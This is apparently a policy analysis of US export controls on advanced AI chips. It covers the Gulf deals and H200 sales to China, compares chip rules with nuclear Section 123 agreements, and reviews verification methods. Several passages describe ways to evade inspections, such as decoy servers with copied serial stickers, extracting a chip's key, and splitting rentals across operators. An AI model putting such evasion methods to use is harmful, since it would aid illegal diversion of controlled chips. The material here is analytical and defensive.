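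Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* argues that press reports overstated how much the rule changed, because BIS must still approve each recipient by name. That is true for most buyers in the UAE. But Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that companies already on the chip list, which are the ones building the campus, can receive certain chips "without a license or license exception".

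The change also means that the State, Defense and Energy Departments no longer have a routine chance to object to a shipment, because there is no license application to review. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. The UAE is now the only country in its export control group that does not belong to any of the international export control regimes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also cited reports that sensitive technology could reach China.

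### What the public can see of the Gulf deals

Saudi Arabia's arrangement is much vaguer. On November 18, 2025, the White House announced an AI memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The next day the two countries' foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that covers the supply of advanced chips. The Commerce Department then approved exports to Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. AGSI asks whether the governments also privately agreed to a longer export schedule. Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's special status, so its buyers still need licenses.

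| Deal | What is official | What comes only from the press or is not public |
|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, May 2025 | Announcements of the campus, of Emirati investment in American data centers and of pledges to prevent diversion | The figure of 500,000 chips a year and G42's share. The full text does not appear to be public |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | The full rule, with the names of approved companies | How many chips those companies have received |
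| Saudi memorandum, November 2025 | Short summaries from both governments | Any agreed volumes or schedule. The full text does not appear to be public |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | The maximum number of chips, and the existence of "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | The requirements themselves, and deliveries so far |

The gaps matter most for the UAE. BIS has described the UAE's license-free treatment as consistent with the May 2025 framework, so outsiders would need its text to judge whether the UAE is meeting its commitments.

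### Sales to China

A President can substantially loosen chip export controls without Congress. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 to China, after years of American policy that kept chips that powerful out of the country. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. Exporters must certify that their Chinese customers screen users to keep out the military, and shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its American sales. The Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff.

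David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than pushing China to make its own. Khawam reports that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the certifications would be hard to verify, partly because buyers could redirect the chips once in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no policy could permit these sales and also be workable, enforceable and safe for American security, so the only sensible course was to ban all AI chip exports to China.

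The number of approvals became public only because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the records show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Beijing had told Chinese companies to pause their orders, so the approvals do not show how many chips China has received.

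### The nuclear and chip procedures side by side

| Step | Nuclear exports | AI chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement required by law | Yes, for reactors, their critical parts and fuel | No |
| Fixed conditions | Nine, in the statute | None in the statute. BIS sets terms by rule or in each license |
| Published text | The agreement, though side letters may be confidential | Rules, but not licenses. The full text of neither Gulf deal appears to be public |
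| Written assessment | A public proliferation assessment with a classified annex | None required |
| Waiting period | 90 days of continuous session | None |
| Vote in Congress | Congress can block an agreement, but needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. It must approve an exempt agreement | No special procedure. Congress would have to pass an ordinary law |
| Cutoff rules | Listed conduct ends exports unless the President waives the cutoff | No automatic cutoff. BIS can revoke licenses, change its rules or restrict a buyer at any time |

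The chip procedure is faster, and its decisions are easier to correct. If G42 began serving a Chinese military laboratory, BIS could take it off the approved list without negotiating with the UAE or waiting for Congress. But a buyer has no assurance that its access will last. Singapore, for example, lost its license-free status without any finding that its government had broken a promise.

The November rule contains a rough counterpart to the nuclear cutoff. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower export control status. It did not define how much evasion would trigger these measures, or require itself to act.

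### Chip bills before Congress

The most ambitious pending bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Before approving a license to export chips like the H200 to China or another "country of concern", the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. For more powerful chips, including Nvidia's best, the department would have to refuse every application. The ban would also cover some new chips at the lower, H200-level threshold, to keep companies from designing products that fall just under the higher one. The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these countries.

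Its drafters copied the notice period from the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block arms sales under that law, none of which succeeded. He argues that notice is still useful because it opens a decision to public debate, and that much of the real bargaining happens before the notice, when senior committee members can informally hold up a sale. Chip licensing does not yet have a custom of informal holds.

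The bill would not give Congress a vote on the UAE or Saudi deals, because neither country is on its list. It would loosen some rules for unlisted countries by exempting approved American cloud companies from certain licenses if they keep ownership and control of the chips.

In July, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Besides the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bills under discussion included the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

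On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because his committee handles export controls. The measures had not become law as of December 5. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

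## Proposals for binding agreements on AI chip exports

Analysts who want firmer rules for chip exports disagree about how binding to make them. Some propose a treaty among governments, while others would settle for common terms that the executive branch publishes and applies. None of the main proposals names Section 123 as its model, though several share features with it. Those that borrow from nuclear policy start from the Nonproliferation Treaty and the IAEA, and one that would give Congress a role takes its procedure from arms sales.

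The reputation of 123 agreements may help explain this. In *Closing the Regulatory Gap in Trump's Middle East Strategy*, written for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, Dent and Ross (2025) discuss nuclear agreements alongside the Gulf chip deals. They call the 123 agreement an important tool for upholding nonproliferation standards, but also "a slow and politically fraught process" that Congress can stall for years. For chips, they propose that the Commerce Department write rules on who may use the computing power remotely.

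### A statute requiring agreements

A law modeled on Section 123 would bar large chip exports to a country until its government had signed an agreement containing conditions set by Congress. The State Department would negotiate and assess each agreement, Congress would have a fixed period to object, and the Commerce Department would still license shipments. The AI OVERWATCH Act would not require any government to sign such an agreement.

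The closest proposal for the Gulf is in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley, 2024), another Washington Institute paper. It compares four policies, ranging from unrestricted sales to a complete ban, and recommends that Washington refuse licenses unless the buyer's country meets specified safeguards. The US government would publish its cybersecurity and export standards in a declassified fact sheet and keep checking that buyers complied. It could also attach conditions about China, such as requiring the partner to screen Chinese investment in sensitive industries.

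Congress would review major deals much as it reviews foreign arms sales, with the administration informally notifying selected committees before announcing a deal. Past administrations have generally respected members' holds on arms sales, but a President could ignore a hold.

Like Section 123, this plan includes published standards, safeguards before trade and congressional review. It does not require a signed agreement between governments, so the main penalty for breaking the rules would be losing access to future chips. Dent and Rumley think that penalty would remain effective because buyers must replace or upgrade their chips every few years.

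### A compact with the Gulf states

In December 2025 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called for a formal "US-GCC AI Compact or Framework Agreement" with the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose members are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States would guarantee the six countries access to chips and speed up approvals by designating them trusted AI allies. It would gain access to Gulf energy and capital for new data centers. The institute estimates that the Gulf could account for 5 to 10 percent of new AI processors worldwide over the next decade.

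Unlike 123 agreements, which permit trade without promising it, a compact of this kind would promise trade. The institute's executive summary lists commercial benefits and faster approvals, but no inspections or penalties. The institute also recommends that each Gulf state build its own computing capacity first and connect the national systems later. Common security terms would be easier to negotiate before construction than after.

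A single compact could prevent each Gulf government from demanding whatever its neighbor had received. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will seek the license-free treatment that the UAE won in July. But the six Gulf countries have different ties to China and different records on export controls. Under a single compact, Washington would have to either hold the UAE to terms strict enough for the least trusted member or give that member the UAE's terms.

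The institute made its proposal before the war with Iran. Iranian drones and missiles have since hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. A guarantee of chip exports would now need a clause letting the United States delay deliveries to a site under attack.

### An international chip treaty

The treaty proposals draw most directly on nuclear history. The earliest is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), an essay whose title echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". It proposes a group led by the United States and its democratic allies, with membership open to most other states. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop nonmembers from undermining the arrangement.

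An international organization would write common standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organization's inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a country that did not comply could be expelled and lose access to chips. O'Keefe acknowledged that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify how the chips are used at an acceptable cost. He also warned that a country might collect shared chips and models and then leave the organization.

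Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out the trade rules in more detail. His "Secure Chips Agreement" follows Article III of the Nonproliferation Treaty, which makes IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Belfield would build up to this in four phases:

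1. **Registry.** Each chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.
2. **Chain of custody.** A record shows who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is answerable for it. Auditors check a random sample.
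3. **Hardware features.** Members require security features in the chips, which could include location checks and limits on linking many chips together.
4. **Withholding.** Members deny large quantities of chips to states outside the system. A state that comes into compliance can regain access.

Only a few governments would need to take part at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in making the chips. The rules would also not affect ordinary electronics, since advanced AI chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips made, according to Belfield.

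Belfield's proposed treaty would restrict the United States much more than Section 123 does. Under a 123 agreement, each buyer deals directly with the United States, and the President can exempt a partner from a condition if Congress approves. Under the treaty, the United States would promise other suppliers not to sell to a country that had failed the agency's assessment, even if the President wanted the sale.

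Belfield expected critics to call the system unfair, as they do the Nonproliferation Treaty, because it would allow only some states to have the technology. He thought Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent the limits. He rejected the objection that the agreement would antagonize China, arguing that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips and that his agreement would give it a way to regain access. That argument is weaker now that the United States has approved H200 sales to China without any such agreement.

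Other treaty proposals aim mainly to stop dangerous AI development. Under the draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members could transfer AI chips only if a treaty body authorized and tracked the transfer, and they would normally refuse sales to nonmembers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which combines export controls with chip tracking and hardware limits to block training runs above a set size. Treaties like these would need much wider participation than a trade agreement with the Gulf. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a related scheme of international export licenses and notes that it would be hard to protect against a country that later breaks the agreement.

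### A common framework without a treaty

In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chavez (2025) argues that the Gulf deals have too little in common to serve as a system. He proposes a middle course in which the US government would publish its criteria for access to chips: how closely a country's interests match American ones, how it intends to use the chips, how well its institutions could protect them, and how large the project is.

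Three kinds of commitment would apply. Governments would sign agreements based on one standard text, with some provisions for individual countries. Chavez cites defense cooperation agreements as the precedent for these agreements. For large or risky projects, the data center operator might also have to join the validated end-user program, which gives American officials inspection rights. Contracts between companies, such as Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42, would cover daily operations.

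He treats size as a separate criterion because of what he calls "drift". An operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand at a time, then more power and another building, without ever triggering a new review of the whole site. Ten additions of 5,000 chips would increase the site's chip count by 50%.

The plan would be quick to adopt because it gives Congress no formal role, but a later administration could abandon it for the same reason. It also depends on buyers needing American permission. When Chavez wrote, no Gulf company appeared to have joined the validated end-user program, and G42 now has little reason to join because it no longer needs licenses for its chips.

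The Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers a benchmark for judging which deals are large enough to need special terms. It considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. It conceded that even this number could support nuclear weapons modeling, but thought limits low enough to prevent that were impractical because customers can rent computing power remotely. The approvals for G42 and Humain, each equivalent to about 130,000 H100s, exceed Carnegie's range. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed the largest trusted American companies to each install more than 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by 2027.

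The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), also writing about strategy after the Diffusion Rule, expected chip controls to widen the American lead over China but warned against complacency.

### What each form would settle

The legal form of an agreement affects how much of it the public sees and whether Congress votes on it. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A President can sign other international agreements without a new vote if existing law gives him enough authority, and the law on chip exports gives him broad authority. American law generally requires the government to publish binding international agreements, except classified texts and some others.

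| Form | What would be public | What Congress would do | Uniform terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute modeled on Section 123 | The conditions, each agreement and an unclassified assessment | Write the conditions, then review each agreement | A common minimum, with stricter terms for some partners |
| Arms-sales procedure (Dent and Rumley) | General security standards | Comment privately before a deal, and perhaps delay it | Common standards, but different conditions about China |
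| Gulf compact (Middle East Institute) | Probably the main text, if it is binding | Possibly nothing, unless the compact needed new law | Within the Gulf, in principle |
| International treaty (O'Keefe, Belfield) | The treaty and the safeguards standards | Approve the treaty and pass laws to carry it out | For all members |
| Common framework (Chavez) | The criteria for access, and perhaps the standard agreement | Nothing formal | A common baseline, adjusted for risk |

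### What binding terms would add

The UAE has both a nuclear agreement and a chip arrangement with the United States, so the two can be compared directly. Its nuclear terms have stayed the same since December 2009, through three changes of president. Washington changed the country's chip terms several times between January 2025 and July 2026, when it lifted the license requirement for G42. Just Security argues that the July decision could be vulnerable if the region's relationships or the leadership in Washington change.

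A long-lasting agreement also keeps bad terms in force. The Saudi nuclear agreement, which opponents consider too weak, would run for 30 years. But the United States could still tighten its own licensing, as it did for China in 2018, because a 123 agreement does not oblige it to sell.

A binding agreement may give buyers less certainty than they expect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 undermined an American promise to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. A chip agreement could include a supply commitment, as the Middle East Institute wants, but a later Congress could override it. The agreement would still help buyers by setting out in advance what they must do to qualify. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that publishing the security requirements for G42 and Humain would give chipmakers and data center operators the certainty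 they need. Dent and Rumley add that a foreign partner may grow frustrated if Congress learns of a deal late and reopens terms the partner thought were settled.

Publication would also show what the United States gets in return. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed open questions after the May 2025 announcements, including what penalties Washington could impose for violations. More than a year later, Just Security found no new security commitment from the UAE in exchange for the July rule. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. If that promise was part of the deal, a published text would let Congress check whether it was kept.

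The case for openness is strongest where officials have private interests. The November 2025 approvals came after Emirati investors bought a stake, valued by Just Security at half a billion dollars, in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals. Chavez describes a wider risk that American AI companies that depend on Gulf money will avoid disputes over governance or human rights to protect it.

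Congressional review would not stop a President with a conflict of interest, because he could veto a resolution against his own agreement. It would make his administration defend the terms in public, but some terms can be kept confidential, as in the Saudi side letters.

Conditions in a statute offer firmer protection than policy does, at least on paper, as the Saudi agreement shows. The administration dropped the Additional Protocol, which Washington had required of new partners only as a matter of policy, but it still submitted the agreement as meeting all nine statutory conditions. Supporters of a chip statute can use this as evidence for putting the most important terms into law.

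The American Foreign Service Association's *Negotiating Nuclear Security*, an account from the first Trump administration, argues that the statutory minimum is better than no standards and no agreement. It would be prudent to expect a similar result from a chip law, which might ensure a basic level of security even if some partners rejected the strictest terms.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can detect diversion through third countries and verify how buyers use their chips, but do not give them the means to do either. A binding agreement would have the same weakness unless it came with inspectors or technical monitoring.

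### How much delay a binding process causes

The history of nuclear agreements supports Dent and Ross's complaint about slowness. The United States and Saudi Arabia began talks in 2009, according to Just Security, and signed only in 2026. In that time Nvidia went from making chips mainly for video games to supplying most of the world's AI data centers. Even a two-year chip negotiation would cover hardware that was out of date by the time the talks ended.

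But the UAE announced its nuclear fuel policy in 2008 and had an agreement in force by the end of 2009, under the same law. Saudi Arabia took much longer, mainly because it rejected terms that the UAE accepted. Congressional review adds months rather than years, even when adjournments lengthen it, as they did for Australia's renewal.

Executive discretion has not been especially fast either. The UAE's chip framework dates from May 2025, and only a "first batch" had reached G42 when BIS lifted the license requirement 14 months later. Just Security attributes the delay partly to disputes within the U.S. government. The deal did not need congressional approval, so Congress could not have delayed it by withholding approval.

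Drafters could reduce the delay by setting a size below which no agreement was necessary, using a standard text, and letting existing license holders continue while talks went on. Chavez's standard agreement would help even if Congress later made it mandatory. In the Euratom case, yearly extensions of nuclear trade took away the pressure to settle, so an interim chip license would need a firm end date and probably a limit on how many chips a buyer could receive under it.

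### Whether buyers would turn to China

Chavez warns that Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies do not wait for American decisions. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* makes a related argument against statutory controls, objecting that the 2025 bill would have revived key features of the Diffusion Rule. Because the bill gave American customers priority, it would have restricted sales even to governments willing to accept strict security terms. A law requiring agreements would allow those sales.

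For now, China probably cannot replace American supply on the scale the Gulf states want. Just Security reported in 2025 that the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced about 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2024, and forecasts for 2025 were about 400,000, fewer than Chinese companies needed. Khawam's figures imply Chinese output equivalent to roughly 450,000 H200s in 2026. The UAE's reported allowance of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year would be about four times that if the chips were GB300s.

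Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concludes that the United States should use its lead in AI chips to impose clear conditions while that lead lasts. Congress took a similar position in 1978, when it set strict nuclear terms while American companies led the reactor market. Today's competitors in the nuclear market ask for less, which weakens American negotiators, according to the American Foreign Service Association. The same could happen with chips. The Middle East Institute thinks China may close the gap within a few years, so agreements signed soon would probably contain stricter terms than later ones.

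### Diplomatic flexibility and rules that age

A President can now trade chips for whatever he most wants from a partner. A proposal in Lawfare would direct Gulf capital toward American priorities, and Dent and Rumley would use chips to reduce a partner's ties with China. A long list of statutory conditions would use up some of that bargaining power before talks began, but fixed minimum conditions would stop a negotiator from trading away security for investment. Deals under the nuclear conditions have still varied in strictness, since the UAE promised far more than the law required and Saudi Arabia little more.

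Foreign governments may dislike formal terms whatever they contain. The Institute for Progress warns that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria want to keep their options open between Washington and Beijing, and may see a long-term partnership as coercive. Similarly, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) expected countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier to seek better treatment or drift toward China, and said they might form their own bloc. Published criteria could ease this resentment by showing countries how to improve their status, but would not remove it, since Washington would still write the criteria.

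The objection that rules become outdated is especially serious for chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a capable model, so any fixed limit goes out of date. They propose letting an expert panel revise the limit, and they cite the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to update the Act's computing thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

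Section 123 is outdated in places, since its nine conditions still leave out the Additional Protocol. Condition 6 has worked better because it lets regulators decide what counts as "adequate" security, so they can adopt new IAEA guidelines without changing the statute or renegotiating any agreement. A chip law could likewise require adequate security and leave chip thresholds and technical standards to the Commerce Department. An administration could also use that discretion to loosen the standards, so Congress might require public notice and a waiting period before any change that weakened them.

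## The nine conditions rewritten for AI chips

A chip law modeled on Section 123 would need its own list of conditions, and the nuclear list is a reasonable first draft. Several of its terms already appear in chip rules, licenses or published proposals. The terms marked "analogy" restate the nuclear condition and do not seem to appear in any of these sources.

| Nuclear condition | Nearest term for chips | Where the term comes from | Means of checking today | Verdict |
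|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards on American supplies | Inspectors may count and locate exported chips for as long as the partner has them | Published proposals, and BIS terms for validated end users | Serial-number audits, and location checks on a small share of chips | Carries over |
| 2. Comprehensive safeguards | The partner declares every large AI data center, whoever made its chips | Published treaty proposals | Satellite images, power use and company records, for large sites only | Carries over in part |
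| 3. No explosive or military use | No work for barred militaries or on listed weapons | Rules and license terms | Customer checks, but no reliable view of what a chip computes | Carries over in part |
| 4. American right of return | The United States may demand chips back after a serious breach | Analogy. Proposals cover only the return of sample chips | Serial numbers on the returned chips | Carries over in part |
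| 5. No transfer without consent | No resale to restricted buyers, or large-scale rental to barred companies, without a license | Rules in force | Shipping papers, location checks and customer records | Carries over for resale, in part for rental |
| 6. Physical security | Protection that matches a site's chips and models | License terms and published proposals | Visits and security tests | Carries over in part |
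| 7. Approval to reprocess, enrich or alter | Approval before a training run above a set size | Published treaty proposals | Operators' own reports and billing records | Fails |
| 8. Approved storage sites | Weights of the most capable models stay at approved sites | Analogy | Access records, which may not reveal a hidden copy | Fails |
| 9. Copied technology | Chips that a partner makes with American technology come under the same terms | Rule in force | Records of the few factories able to make them | Carries over |

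Most of the published proposals concern treaties on AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. On-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations each appear in seven. Advance approval of training runs and switches that could disable a chip each appear in only four.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to control at the factory. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Condition 9 therefore carries over. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States already applies export controls to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, without needing an agreement. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept this rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips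 in November 2026.

After delivery, three physical differences work against the parallel:

- **Using a chip does not change it.** A reactor leaves plutonium that inspectors can measure, but a chip looks the same whether it has run a weapons simulation or a shopping site. This defeats condition 7, because an unapproved training run leaves nothing to weigh, and it weakens condition 3.
- **The product is a file.** An approved storage site cannot confine model weights, because copies may exist elsewhere. This defeats condition 8. It also defeats the parts of conditions 1, 4 and 5 that would cover what a partner makes with American supplies.
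- **Smaller sites are hard to find.** Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This weakens condition 2. A hidden site just under that size could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days.

The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for the world's largest AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites it identified hold 15 percent of about 20 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced nearly 16 million of the chips to their owners, but a chip's owner may keep it anywhere. The search covered only large facilities, so a government with inspectors and legal powers could find more.

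### Counting chips at a site

Inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel assemblies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026) describes a procedure in which the operator first sends its export license, inventory, rack map and delivery records. Inspectors then visit, choose chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the numbers reported to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as the best-established of the highly effective methods, though labor-intensive.

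Inspectors do not have to check every chip. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding its chip in place. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 chips are missing, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. If 10 are missing, it takes about 26,000, more than a quarter of the total.

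The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with 35,000 chips, the number approved for Humain, 300 checks would again be enough to detect a 1 percent loss. Detecting the loss of a single 72-chip rack would take about 1,400 checks, but an inspector may not need to detect a loss that small.

This arithmetic holds only if inspectors can tell when a chip is missing. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, the indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had been shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. If decoys like these fooled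 inspectors half the time, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 300. If the decoys always worked, even checking every chip would find nothing. Inspectors should therefore test whether the equipment runs. A stronger test is to verify a powered-on chip's identity using the cryptographic key stored inside it.

Inspectors also need an accurate list to check against. BIS has records of what companies have shipped, which may differ from what a site holds today. Data centers in the validated end-user program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and an agreement could extend those requirements to every large buyer. BIS has too few staff to visit sites often. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

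### Checking location from a distance

Under one proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or commercial office for inspection. A chip already in China would probably miss the deadline.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers routinely replace failed chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and a round of 300 returns would add two-thirds to that number. That is a bigger increase than Avellar and Grunewald suggest, though 300 chips is only 0.3 percent of the site's total.

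Location checks over the internet don't require shipping anything. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away, or 600 if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in China. Smugglers can delay a reply, which makes a chip seem farther away, but they cannot make its signal travel faster than light. The method works only on chips that are installed and online, so it would not catch a diversion during shipping.

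The technology has moved quickly. In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated these checks as highly feasible but two to four years away. Developers have since built a basic version for H100s, and on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of Epoch's worldwide count.

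The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a location-checking bill, in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement supports his account, at least for customers who cooperate.

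*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had cleared three chip measures for the annual defense bill by December 4, with the AI OVERWATCH Act as the centerpiece.

Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, load the key into a decoy near the server and move the real chip elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences rather than by a stored key. Their program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. In a test on 24 H200s, it identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

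The method is not yet ready for use. A test on 24 chips is little evidence that it can tell 100,000 apart. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, while location checks depend on millisecond timing. If a smuggler could speed up the program by only 10 milliseconds, the time saved could hide a move of 1,000 kilometers.

### Barred uses

An agreement modeled on condition 3 would have to specify which computing jobs it bars, and inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a job does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even with honest operators, the software would raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software was right 95 percent of the time on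 both kinds of job, it would flag about 48 training runs and wrongly flag about 48 other jobs. The software also could not tell a medical model from a weapons model.

Meters inside the chip could show how much computing a customer had done. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, together using about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would stop working once it had used up an authorized allowance. Nobody has built a working prototype. Estimates put development at 18 months to four years, and widespread use another four years after that. H100s already count their operations, but their owners might be able to tamper with the counters. A meter would also measure only the amount of computing, not its purpose.

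For now, an agreement could more easily bar customers, as BIS's remote-access rule does, than bar uses. Auditors could compare the computing power a provider sold to each customer with the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of computing sales as medium in effectiveness and line-of-business checks as low. Neither would do much about an approved university that ran a forbidden project.

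### Resale and rental to others

Resale is the closest match to condition 5, because a chip that changes hands is still a physical object under American export law. But the chip is hard to track through a long chain of sellers, in which a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it, though they must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. A chip agreement could require the partner's government to police its resellers.

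For rentals, the November rule follows chips much as nuclear obligations follow material. It binds whoever holds the chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rental deals contestable, and Nvidia supports legislation to give the rule explicit authority. Writing the rule into a chip statute would strengthen its legal basis.

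The rule's limit of about 760 H200s applies separately to each data center or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 750 from each of ten unconnected operators and control 7,500 without any operator exceeding the limit. Combining them for one large training run would be difficult, but startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. If the company linked the sites itself, BIS might count them together, but the individual operators might not know. A registry of large rentals, shared among operators or reported to BIS, would reveal the total.

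### Cutting off supply or recalling chips

Recalling chips would be much easier than recalling a reactor. A large cargo plane could carry Humain's 35,000 chips, still in their racks, in about half a dozen flights. But the host government would have to cooperate just after a serious dispute with Washington. If the agreement copied India's, the United States would have to pay fair market value, probably more than a billion dollars if the chips were still fairly new. The partner would keep any models it had trained.

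| Measure | Available today? | How soon it would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold new chips | Yes | Over several years | Installed chips keep running |
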